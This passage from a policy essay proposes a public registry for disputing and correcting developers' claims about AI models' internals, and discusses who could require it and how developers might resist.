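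Outsiders could rarely test claims about closed models directly, but they could challenge the methods behind them. For example, tests found mostly false descriptions from natural language autoencoders with high reconstruction scores. That finding would justify a warning on any claim that treats a high score as evidence that the descriptions are true. If each entry listed the methods it depends on, software could automatically add that warning to every affected claim.

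### Who could require it

The easiest place to start is with conferences, which could ask authors to register their main claims and link to later disputes. The Othello-GPT and ROME papers both appeared at major conferences. Research funders could require the same of their grantees, as one funder did for protein structures. Neither conferences nor funders have much power over a system card that a company publishes on its own website.

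The EU's AI Office could ask for a public correction history when a developer uses evidence about a model's internals to show that it has managed a risk. Outside evaluators who work inside companies could require, as a condition of their reviews, the right to file disputes, including ones whose evidence must stay private.

Developers have understandable reasons to resist a system for disputing and correcting their claims. A withdrawn safety claim could become evidence in a lawsuit, especially if the company had relied on it to release a model. Rivals could file disputes to waste researchers' time, and a proper reply might reveal how the company trains its models. Requiring evidence and keeping reviews confidential would reduce the last two problems, but not the legal risk.

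A badly designed rule could also punish openness. A company that publishes twenty claims about its models' internals may have to correct three, and so look less reliable than a company that publishes none. It would be fairer to require entries only for claims that a developer uses to justify a release, and to list developers that offer no internal evidence. Entries for exploratory research could stay voluntary, so that teams would still have reason to publish interesting but uncertain findings.
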